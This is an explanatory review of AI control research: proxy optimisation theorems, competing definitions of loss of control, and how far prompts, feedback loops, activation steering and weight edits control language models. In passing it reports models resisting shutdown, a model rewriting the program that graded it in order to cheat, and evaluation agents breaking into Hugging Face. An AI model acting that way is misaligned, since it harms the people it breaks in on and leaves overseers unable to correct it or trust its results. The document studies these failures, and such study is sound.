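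- A person cares about L features of the world. Her utility U is continuous and rises with every one of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is also continuous and rises with every feature.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The person gives the robot a proxy, a simplified goal that rises with some of the features and leaves out the rest.
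- The robot moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go. Nobody changes the proxy or stops the robot.

The first theorem is that if the state settles, every feature left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either violate the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or bring utility below u. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the person's utility ends at or below u if some feature the proxy omits can fall far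 enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and resources limit the two so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. If the robot starts at x = 2 and y = 4 and moves along the limit, this happens:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
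| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.3 | −1.73 | 2.57 |
| 4.32 | −5.23 | −0.91 |

At first the proxy works well, and utility rises to its highest possible value. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than the last. The final gain of 0.02 reduces it by 3.5 units. Happiness can never go above about 4.322, so if beauty had no minimum, utility would fall forever while happiness barely rose.

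Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers use the first two as the proxy because they are easier to measure. If no feature can go below zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each measured feature and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, whereas five of each of the four would total 20.

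The theorem applies to machines that maximise something, which a thermostat does not do. If the person asked for a happiness of 3 and the robot stopped there, she would keep 3.58 of beauty. A target can still be too high, as 4.32 would be, but most of the damage in the table comes from the last 3% of the gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the theorem among works on reducing risk by limiting how hard a system optimises.

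In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer summarised the theorem as roughly that an agent will do arbitrarily badly if part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The theorem does need such a region, but the summary leaves out the more surprising result that every incomplete proxy leads the robot there, whatever route it takes.

Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show optimising the proxy leaves anyone worse off in practice. If neither feature can go below zero, a robot that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends with a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty, so utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If we map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, the robot ruins beauty as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

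Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. Some unmentioned feature must be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. A start at x = 3 and y = 3, with a utility of 6, meets the condition, because the best state without beauty has a utility of only 4.25. The first theorem then guarantees that the person ends up worse off than she began. This version is more useful, because people can often judge whether they would give up all of some unmeasured thing for as much as they could get of the measured ones.

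### Can people repair the proxy as they go?

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. If x = 2 and y = 2 at the start, the robot could then raise happiness to 4 while beauty stayed at 2, giving a utility of 6. If x = 2 and y = 4, it could do nothing, because the resources are already in use. They expect the rule to be hard to apply, since the list of omitted features is long and largely unknown.

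Another remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each revision, the person chooses the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. At x = 2 and y = 4, a unit of resources buys four times as much happiness as beauty, so happiness is the right proxy. Past 3.32, beauty is. Each step is then guaranteed to be an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If they combine the two remedies, letting the robot trade only between the most and least sensitive features, the process converges on the best feasible state. (This also requires U to be concave and C convex, as in the usual case of diminishing returns and rising costs.)

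The assumption about waste matters because a wasteful robot might destroy a large amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone could respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. In that worst case, being able to stop the robot and change its goal is no better than never starting it.

Neth points out that revising the proxy in this way requires people to measure every feature and its sensitivity. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth considers a weaker strategy of running the robot until things seem to be getting worse overall, then switching it off and looking for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult if the harm comes late or has several causes. They also need a switch that works,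 and Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

In the mathematics, switching the robot off sets the rate of change of every feature to zero, so the world stays exactly as it was. That assumption fits a machine like a lathe. But if the robot had been flying an aircraft, or had become a hospital's only scheduler, utility would keep falling after someone switched it off.

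Including every feature people care about in a proxy is not enough either. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about work at Dovetail Research, considers proxies that rise with all of these features but give them the wrong weights. An AI system that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but still serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them. In Neth's example, a proxy of 10x + y leads to a utility of about 5.05, less than the 6 available at x = 2 and y = 4. The post proves only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

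### How much must people lose before they have lost control?

"Loss of control" can refer to very small losses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that in road safety it can mean a skid that takes a car off its intended path, which the driver may correct a second later. The threshold is equally low in Leveson's approach to safety, where, as Barrett and colleagues explain, control has been lost whenever a system leaves the limits set for its safe operation.

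Most definitions written for AI are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition instead required that there be no clear path to regaining control, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. The difference matters when people depend on a system. If a country could regain control of its power grid only by turning off the electricity for a month, it would have a clear but extremely costly path, so only the 2026 report's wording would cover the case.

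Under the European Union's code of practice, control depends on whether people can "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "or" leaves it unclear whether losing one of these abilities counts as losing control. If it does, a company that can shut down a model but cannot reliably direct it has already lost control. If people must lose all three, that company is still in control. The code does not address regaining control. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

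US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 with a much lower threshold for loss of control. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the bill's definition includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this would cover the Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip.

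Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They base the degrees on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both when they placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales.

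| Definition | People can stop the system but not steer it | They lose control for an hour, then regain it cheaply | They lose control for good, but little harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Depends on the meaning of "or" | Counts | Counts |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Does not count if stopping is cheap | Does not count | Counts |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Counts | Counts | Counts |
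| Stix and colleagues | Depends on the harm done before the stop | Deviation, if the harm is small | Fits none of the three degrees |

The last entry shows a weakness in the three degrees. A harmless program that copies itself from computer to computer and that nobody can remove is completely out of control, but it is too persistent to count as a deviation and does too little damage to count as either of the other two. The degrees measure how bad an event is, which an emergency planner needs to know, rather than how much control people have lost. An AI system could also do enormous damage while obeying its user perfectly.

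Other scales combine the two similarly. The highest level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* requires both that corrective measures no longer work and that harm is large-scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition. It separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and excludes lesser losses because they need a different response.

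Whether loss of control has already happened also depends on the threshold. The International AI Safety Report said in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues looked specifically at systems that seek power and resist correction, and rated the evidence for the risk as "weakly plausible", based on models available up to mid-2025. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no real-world case had been confirmed, but cited an observatory that had documented hundreds of incidents of worrying behaviour. These statements are consistent if most of the incidents were small and people could end them. Apollo Research, which published the playbook, notes that some definitions already include failures of current systems, while others are limited to highly advanced AI.

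In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR reported the following month. On the broader reading of the EU code, this failure to direct the agents reliably is enough for loss of control. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, it would count only if regaining control had been extremely costly or impossible.

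Stix and colleagues worry about defining loss of control too broadly or too narrowly. If every deviation counts, people may stop taking the term seriously. If only irreversible cases count, developers may overlook smaller failures that could have served as warnings. The second mistake is worse for anyone running a machine, because by the time an irreversible loss is certain, they can do nothing about it.

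## At which level can people control a language model?

The company that develops a language model can change every number in it, so it certainly has more ways of acting on the model than most of its customers, who can only type. It is less clear how much control these give the company, because each works at a different level of description, and people mostly care about the coarsest level.

### Four descriptions of the same model

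To answer a question, a language model's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and produces new lists called activations. From the last layer's activations, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

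People can describe a language model by its weights, its activations, the tokens it produces, or traits of the finished text, such as its formality. If the model uses tools, the last description also includes what it does with them.

| Description | What a person can set | What a person can read | Who usually has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any number, in practice mostly through training | Every number, though few mean anything alone | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
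| Activations | Any number, while the model runs | Every number, plus estimates of features such as sentiment | The same people |
| Tokens | Which tokens to allow, force or forbid | The text, and sometimes the probabilities | The developer, and customers in part |
| Traits and conduct | Only the prompt | Scores from a person or a program | Anyone |

The four levels do not form a simple scale from fine to coarse, because the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas the activations also depend on the prompt. A complete fine description would include the weights, the prompt and the random choices among tokens.

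*Controllable AI* orders similar levels by speed, with the weights as the slowest. Training changes them by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where θ is the list of weights, L measures how badly the model does on some examples, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The developer chooses the examples and the measure, and the rule chooses the weights. The survey argues that training cannot guarantee conduct that depends on circumstances nobody listed in advance, so something also has to sense and correct the model while it runs.

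Developers can control words exactly by setting tokens, so a forbidden token never appears in a reply. But a trait such as formality belongs to the whole reply, and ordinary generation doesn't revise tokens once they are chosen, so early mistakes stay in the text and affect what follows. *Controllable AI* describes an experimental method that corrects the text at every step, taking the rest of the reply into account. The method's final error was roughly a tenth of that of ordinary generation.

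### Asking for a degree of formality

Most users want text with certain traits, and a prompt is their only input. To find out whether that input is enough, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control process. Let x₀ be the opening text, xₜ the model's reply at turn t, and uₜ the user's message. Then

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀) and yₜ = h(xₜ),

where φ is the model and h is a program that scores the reply. The method requires no knowledge of what happens inside φ.

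The reachable set of an opening contains every score that some series of messages can produce from it after t turns. The system is controllable on a set of scores if those scores are reachable from every opening. A single opening can make this condition fail, so Cheng and colleagues also define a weaker version, which requires a score to be reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. Their example has four openings, and the user asks for sentences of various lengths. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, those lengths form the controllable set for α = 0.25.

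If scores must match exactly, no model can produce every degree of formality. Formality scores run from 0 to 1, and there are more numbers in that range than possible texts, so most scores belong to no text. Cheng and colleagues make the question of whether a model can produce every degree nontrivial by describing the outcome more coarsely, with a tolerance, γ. With γ = 0.1, a request for 0.33 succeeds if the text scores between 0.23 and 0.43.

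They then estimate the reachable set by sampling. Suppose the scores fall into N bins, and we ignore any bin that receives less than a share p of the replies. To find all the remaining bins with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

replies. The second term comes from the chance that m replies all miss one particular bin, which is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, multiplied by the number of bins. With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 replies are enough.

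That covers a single opening. To make a claim about at least 90% of openings, a tester must also try k ≥ log(εδ)/log(1 − α) openings, where ε limits how far the estimate may overstate the controllable set. The estimate for each opening must also be more reliable, because the chances of error add up. If ε is 0.05, about 12,700 conversations (64 openings with 198 each) give 95% confidence overall. The bounds hold for any model, but only for the kind of prompt the tester used, so anyone who rewords the prompts has to repeat the test.

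The main experiment used three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion weights each. The user asked for a story with a randomly chosen degree of formality. After each miss, the user gave the model the score and told it whether the story had been too formal or too informal. No model was fully controllable within five turns when the first prompt contained no examples. Adding five example stories with different degrees of formality made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B fully controllable, but not SmolLM3-3B.

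Feedback worked less smoothly than it does in a thermostat, and the models often overshot. One user asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 25.65%. It wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. Another user asked for 96.31%. The model kept writing lines like "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, even though the user repeatedly said they were too formal. All the replies to this second request count as successes under a tolerance of 0.1.

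Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some prompt produces a story at each extreme of formality. So the model can produce a score outside the controllable set, but this way of asking does not reliably produce it.

### Reaching a value and getting it on request

Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without giving them examples. Larger versions could reach a wider range of formality, but accuracy levelled off at around 4 billion weights. The largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. This is modestly better than picking formalities at random, which would give an average error of 0.33, but about the same as ignoring the request and always writing at a formality of 0.5. With five examples, the much smaller Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09, so good examples mattered more than size in this task.

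The results for images were similarly uneven. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best generator, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but its typical error was about 3.5 objects.

Users asked two image generators for specific percentages of colour saturation. The images covered the whole range of saturations, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so users could not reliably get the saturation they asked for.

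If someone shuffles the 21 numbers on a heating dial, the house can still reach all 21 temperatures, but a person who turns the dial to 20 may get 13. If the shuffle is permanent, a successful controller exists, and she can find it by trying each setting once and writing down what it does. She can then have the house at any temperature she likes. If the numbers shuffle again every time she touches the dial, she has no control, even though the house can still reach every temperature. The saturation result does not show how far such a list, made for one prompt, would work for others.

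A model can also do what people ask most of the time without being controllable. When asked for an odd or an even number, SmolLM3-3B was usually right, but it failed the test because it did not produce both kinds of number from enough of the openings.

### Larger models and a loop around them

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the figures may be weak evidence about them. Tests on somewhat larger models suggest that size alone does not remove the problem. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and models with 70 billion weights, among others. Within a family, the newer or larger models were somewhat better at changing a text by the amount requested. But in all the models, a request to change one trait still had severe side effects on other traits, and more elaborate prompts helped only slightly.

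*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models could write at a requested reading difficulty. It defined five levels by school grade, using the average of four standard formulas. Given a single prompt, the models wrote at the requested level in 21% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. That is close to the result expected with no control, because a model that wrote every text at the same level would be right about a fifth of the time.

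They then put the models inside a feedback loop. Ordinary code measured the text, and if it was outside the requested level, the code prompted the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. The code kept an edit only if the text moved closer to the target and still contained enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, the text reached the requested level in 92% to 99% of cases, and two rounds were enough on average.

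The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the single prompts started from nothing and the loop started from an existing text. The same formulas also guided the loop and measured its success, and a text can satisfy them without being easier for a child to read. The loop's check on content would detect a missing name but not a false statement about the person. Still, two of the models took part in both tests, and the difference in measured grade is too large for these problems to explain. Nobody examined the models' internals or changed their weights. Like cruise control, the method needed a measurement to correct against, and formulas can provide one for reading grade but not for the honesty of a legal argument.

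### Pushing on the activations

People with access to a model's internals can influence a trait more directly. In activation steering, they add a list of numbers to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs, without changing its weights.

*Controllable AI* describes a simple version with a sensor and an actuator. The sensor estimates a feature, such as how negative the text is, by a weighted sum of the activations, ζ = w·h + b, where h is the activations and w and b are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples. If ζ rises above a permitted maximum, the actuator makes the smallest change that brings it back,

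u = (ζₘₐₓ − ζ)w/‖w‖².

For example, suppose a layer had only two activations, h = (2, 1), with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. Then ζ is 10. If the maximum is 5, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8), which gives (1.4, 0.2) and brings ζ down to 5. When the feature is already in range, the controller adds nothing. This method made text from Llama-3-8B less negative without making it less natural, and it slowed down a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

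A push at one layer changes what later layers do, and correcting each layer separately doesn't account for this. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that small changes to a layer's input produce nearly proportional changes in its output. This let them use the kind of linear model that engineers use for aircraft and plan each push to account for its later effects. Their controller steered toxicity, truthfulness and refusals better than earlier methods. The approximation is local, so it is less certain to hold for large pushes. However, software can read every activation exactly, an advantage that engineers controlling a flexible satellite lack.

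But it is still difficult to know how hard to push, because the strength of a push has no fixed meaning. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated the strength. They applied pushes of different strengths to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for traits such as sycophancy, humour and apathy. They then used the resulting curve to choose the strength for a requested score. When they aimed for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B on new questions, the replies averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

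Across seven traits, the average error was about 5 to 6 points, counting only the requests that the pushes could reach. Of 28 requests per model, those were 22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20 for Qwen3-8B and only half, 14, for Gemma-3-4B. This is roughly the reverse of the saturation result, where the whole range was reachable but the requests meant almost nothing. The scores are also averages over a hundred replies, so any single reply could be far from the target.

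The marks also become outdated. After Jin and colleagues trained the steering component further, a sycophancy score of 60 took a strength of 0.87 instead of 1.49, and an evil score of 60 took 1.22. Anyone still using the old marks would have steered the model much too strongly.

A more basic worry is that steering a model more strongly in one direction may not produce more of the same trait. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed one direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also constructed two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one.

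Hewitt deliberately trained these directions, so they do not show how often an ordinary steering direction misbehaves. He answers that the usual ways of finding directions are no more natural than his, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural". That seems fair, but the practical answer for someone who wants to use a particular direction is to test it over the range of strengths they plan to use, as Jin and colleagues did.

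### Swapping one run's thoughts into another

A person who changes an activation usually has a hypothesis about what it represents, for example that a certain direction represents negative sentiment. Researchers can test such hypotheses with causal abstraction. They describe a simple procedure that the model might be following and specify which internal state corresponds to each step. They then run the model on two inputs, copy the state for one step from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts.

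In one example task, a network is given two pairs of symbols. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The proposed explanation is that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| A B C C | No | Yes | No |
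| First run, with the state for "first pair matches?" copied from the second | No | No | Yes |

Both original runs output "no", so if copying the state changes the output to "yes", that is good evidence for the proposed explanation. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the explanation predicts the output correctly. This test is stricter than reading a feature from the activations, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

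The test depends on the map from internal states to steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any procedure fits any network perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments on the task above and on a language task, flexible maps gave nearly perfect scores even for untrained networks with random weights.

This might happen when a layer's activations are different for every input and therefore identify it. A flexible map can then recover the input, do the calculation itself, and select a state that leads to the predicted answer. Similarly, someone could write a codebook that turns a shopping list into any message, but the message would come from the codebook rather than the list.

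The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, particularly linear ones, which treat each step as a direction in the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this partly on the grounds that nobody had yet found a step in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map, although researchers had found non-linear cases in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Others think that even linear maps are too permissive, or that they rule out too much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* itself recommends linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

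The flexible maps also worked on new inputs, so they had not just memorised their examples. The objection therefore seems right about maps without limits, and a high score means little unless the researchers say what kind of map they allowed. For control, it also matters how much of the work the network does after a simple push. The more it does, the more useful the map is to a controller. A map that works on an untrained network must be supplying the procedure itself, so a person who steers the network with it is not adjusting a procedure the network already has. Hewitt's result suggests that we should not assume a linear map that passes at one strength will also pass at another.

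### Are single neurons the right unit?

Researchers can describe activations by neurons as well as by directions. In a language model, a neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activations. For several years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) attributed this to neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to describe the activations in terms of features that mix fewer unrelated things.

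Two papers challenged that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in neurons can be as compact as one in the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many neurons that appear to mix several jobs have one job that grew. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

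Cammarata's colleagues later published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the main part of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish passages that would activate them from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

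Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 22% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict Cammarata, since a larger model can need more neurons per token even if each neuron does only one thing. But nobody can follow what a model is doing by reading 286,000 neuron descriptions per token.

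People who want to control a model can be less particular about which level of description they use, since they mainly need to know what happens when they intervene. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested models with public weights and found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. The best unit for steering a model may therefore not be the best for detection. An early result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests the same for learned features, since a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer.

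The right unit to change also depends on the desired outcome. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. Changing one neuron can work well for controlling a model's tone of voice but be useless for changing its answer about who wrote a Gospel.

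Pushing a neuron hard can also have effects that its normal function would not suggest. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In about 4% of cases the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Another language model sorted the replies and no person has checked them, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

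All of this work used models whose weights are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' own models, although at least some of the work probably transfers.

### What does access to every weight give?

Someone with full access to a model's weights has more inputs than she could ever use. For nearly any behavior she might want, some setting of the weights would probably produce it. She is like the person with the shuffled dial, except that she has billions of dials and turning one changes what the others do.

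A person cannot list what every change to a model does by trying them all. A model like Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights, and changing one per second to see what happens would take 250 years. Even the *Neuron Persona Library*, with far fewer units and only one question, needed almost 1.9 million replies. Finding out how pushes on two neurons combine would have meant testing about 98 billion pairs.

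Training avoids the search because, for any outcome a developer can score, the gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once to improve the score slightly. This is why developers can shape models at all, but the gradient covers only the outcome they score, on the examples they have. *Controllable AI* describes a model in training that could rewrite the program that graded its code. Its early attempts to cheat this way failed, and it learned to solve the problems instead. Once cheating earned more reward than further improvement, it went back to cheating, even though the developers had complete access to the weights throughout.

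A recent case seemed to show that direct editing could replace training. Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and it did so by writing a short program that changed some of the weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, found that the edit was activation steering in another form. If a layer turns its neurons' activations a into the output Wa, then replacing the weights W with W + vsᵀ turns the output into

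Wa + (s·a)v.

The new weights push the output along a fixed direction v, with a strength that depends on the current activations.

Astra found v, a direction for looping, by reading the small model's attempts at mathematics, confirming that they often got stuck in loops, writing short examples with and without repetition, and using the difference between them. It did not find v by looking at weights, but access to the weights was useful because Astra already had a coarse description of what was going wrong and a way to connect it to the activations. Without those, it would have had no basis for choosing which of the hundreds of millions of weights to change.

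Developers may succeed in changing a model's weights without getting the result they wanted. They sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, then test it with questions on the subject and treat a lower score as evidence of forgetting. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though the scores fell.

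## Who is in control when nobody follows the details?

Developers can change any weight in a model without being sure how that will affect its behavior. If such a model drives a car and the car hits a cyclist, a court will still want to know who was in control. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the control people need over an autonomous system to be responsible for what it does. The best-known philosophical account of it begins with a theory of ordinary human action.

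### Acting for reasons

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the name "guidance control" to the control that moral responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise it as two conditions on the process that leads to an action:

1. The process responds to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to do something else and get the person to do it.
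2. The process is the person's own. She sees that her decisions have effects and that others may judge her for them, and she has appropriate evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to go outside and help a neighbour, but his fear stops him, so he fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but they are someone else's reasons, so he fails the second. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter is still responsible, because he knows the result is random and has chosen to rely on it.

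A person can have guidance control, unlike control in Dennett's sense, even when she couldn't have got a different result. Suppose a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor does nothing, but would have forced the car to the right if she had started to go left. She couldn't have made the car go left, but she still guided it, because her own decision produced the turn and she would have braked if a child had run into the road.

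### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people who act through machines. They treat the machine as part of the process that leads from someone's reasons to the result, so their two conditions apply to the people and the machine together.

The first condition is tracking. The whole system must respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would be different if the temperature were different. A system can give right answers without tracking. In one of the paper's examples, a program learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies, and it classified new photos correctly. But it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow in them, so it would have classified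 a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The name refers to tracing responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

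The same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Engineers who know that a system cannot detect objects in fog may assume that its operators will allow for this. The operators may accept responsibility for the system while believing that fog does not affect it. Nobody then meets the condition, even though the two groups together have the necessary knowledge and responsibility.

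### An automated car on its way home

Suppose a woman tells her car to take her home in time for a football match, and falls asleep. An hour later the car turns right, though nobody intended that turn. But the car has left the motorway because she wanted to go home, and it slows near a school because legislators set a limit there nine years earlier. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged such reasons by how close they are to the action, with an intention to turn right at one end and broad plans at the other.

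Distant reasons can satisfy the tracking condition if the car would have behaved differently had they been different. The car would have stayed on the motorway if the woman had asked for her sister's house, and it would have passed the school faster if the legislators had chosen a higher limit. The passenger determines where the car goes without choosing any movement of the wheel, much as the person at the heating dial determines the temperature without choosing the path of any molecule.

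Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides the car's task into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and choosing an action. The car should disregard some reasons. It should respect its passenger's choice of destination but not her wish to cause a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. It should also keep to the speed limit even if she doesn't mind speeding. The tracking condition requires only that the reasons belong to some human, so a car that overrules its passenger in favour of traffic law can still be under human control, though not entirely under hers.

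City planners can also help satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lanes, where it never meets them.

Tracing is often harder to arrange. Suppose the manufacturer makes the person in the driver's seat responsible, and the car warns her three seconds before she must take over. At 108 kilometres per hour, it covers 90 metres in that time. If she needs eight seconds to look up and understand the situation, the car will have travelled 240 metres before she can do anything useful. She can't act on her responsibility in time, even if she signed a form accepting it.

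In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The candidates for blame included the test driver, the engineers, the company, and the legislators who had allowed the car on public roads. As Kozlovski explains, the tracing condition requires that somebody had the training and the practical means to act on their responsibility before the crash, so choosing someone to blame afterwards would not satisfy it.

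| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The car reliably avoids cyclists, and an engineer knows its limits and answers for it | Met | Met |
| The car avoids cyclists only in clear weather. Its engineers expect drivers to know this, and the drivers don't | Met in clear weather | Not met |
| The car cannot recognise cyclists, but it has separate lanes, approved by an official who understands why it needs them | Met | Met |
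| The car cannot recognise cyclists, and its maker knowingly releases it among them to save money | Unclear | Met |

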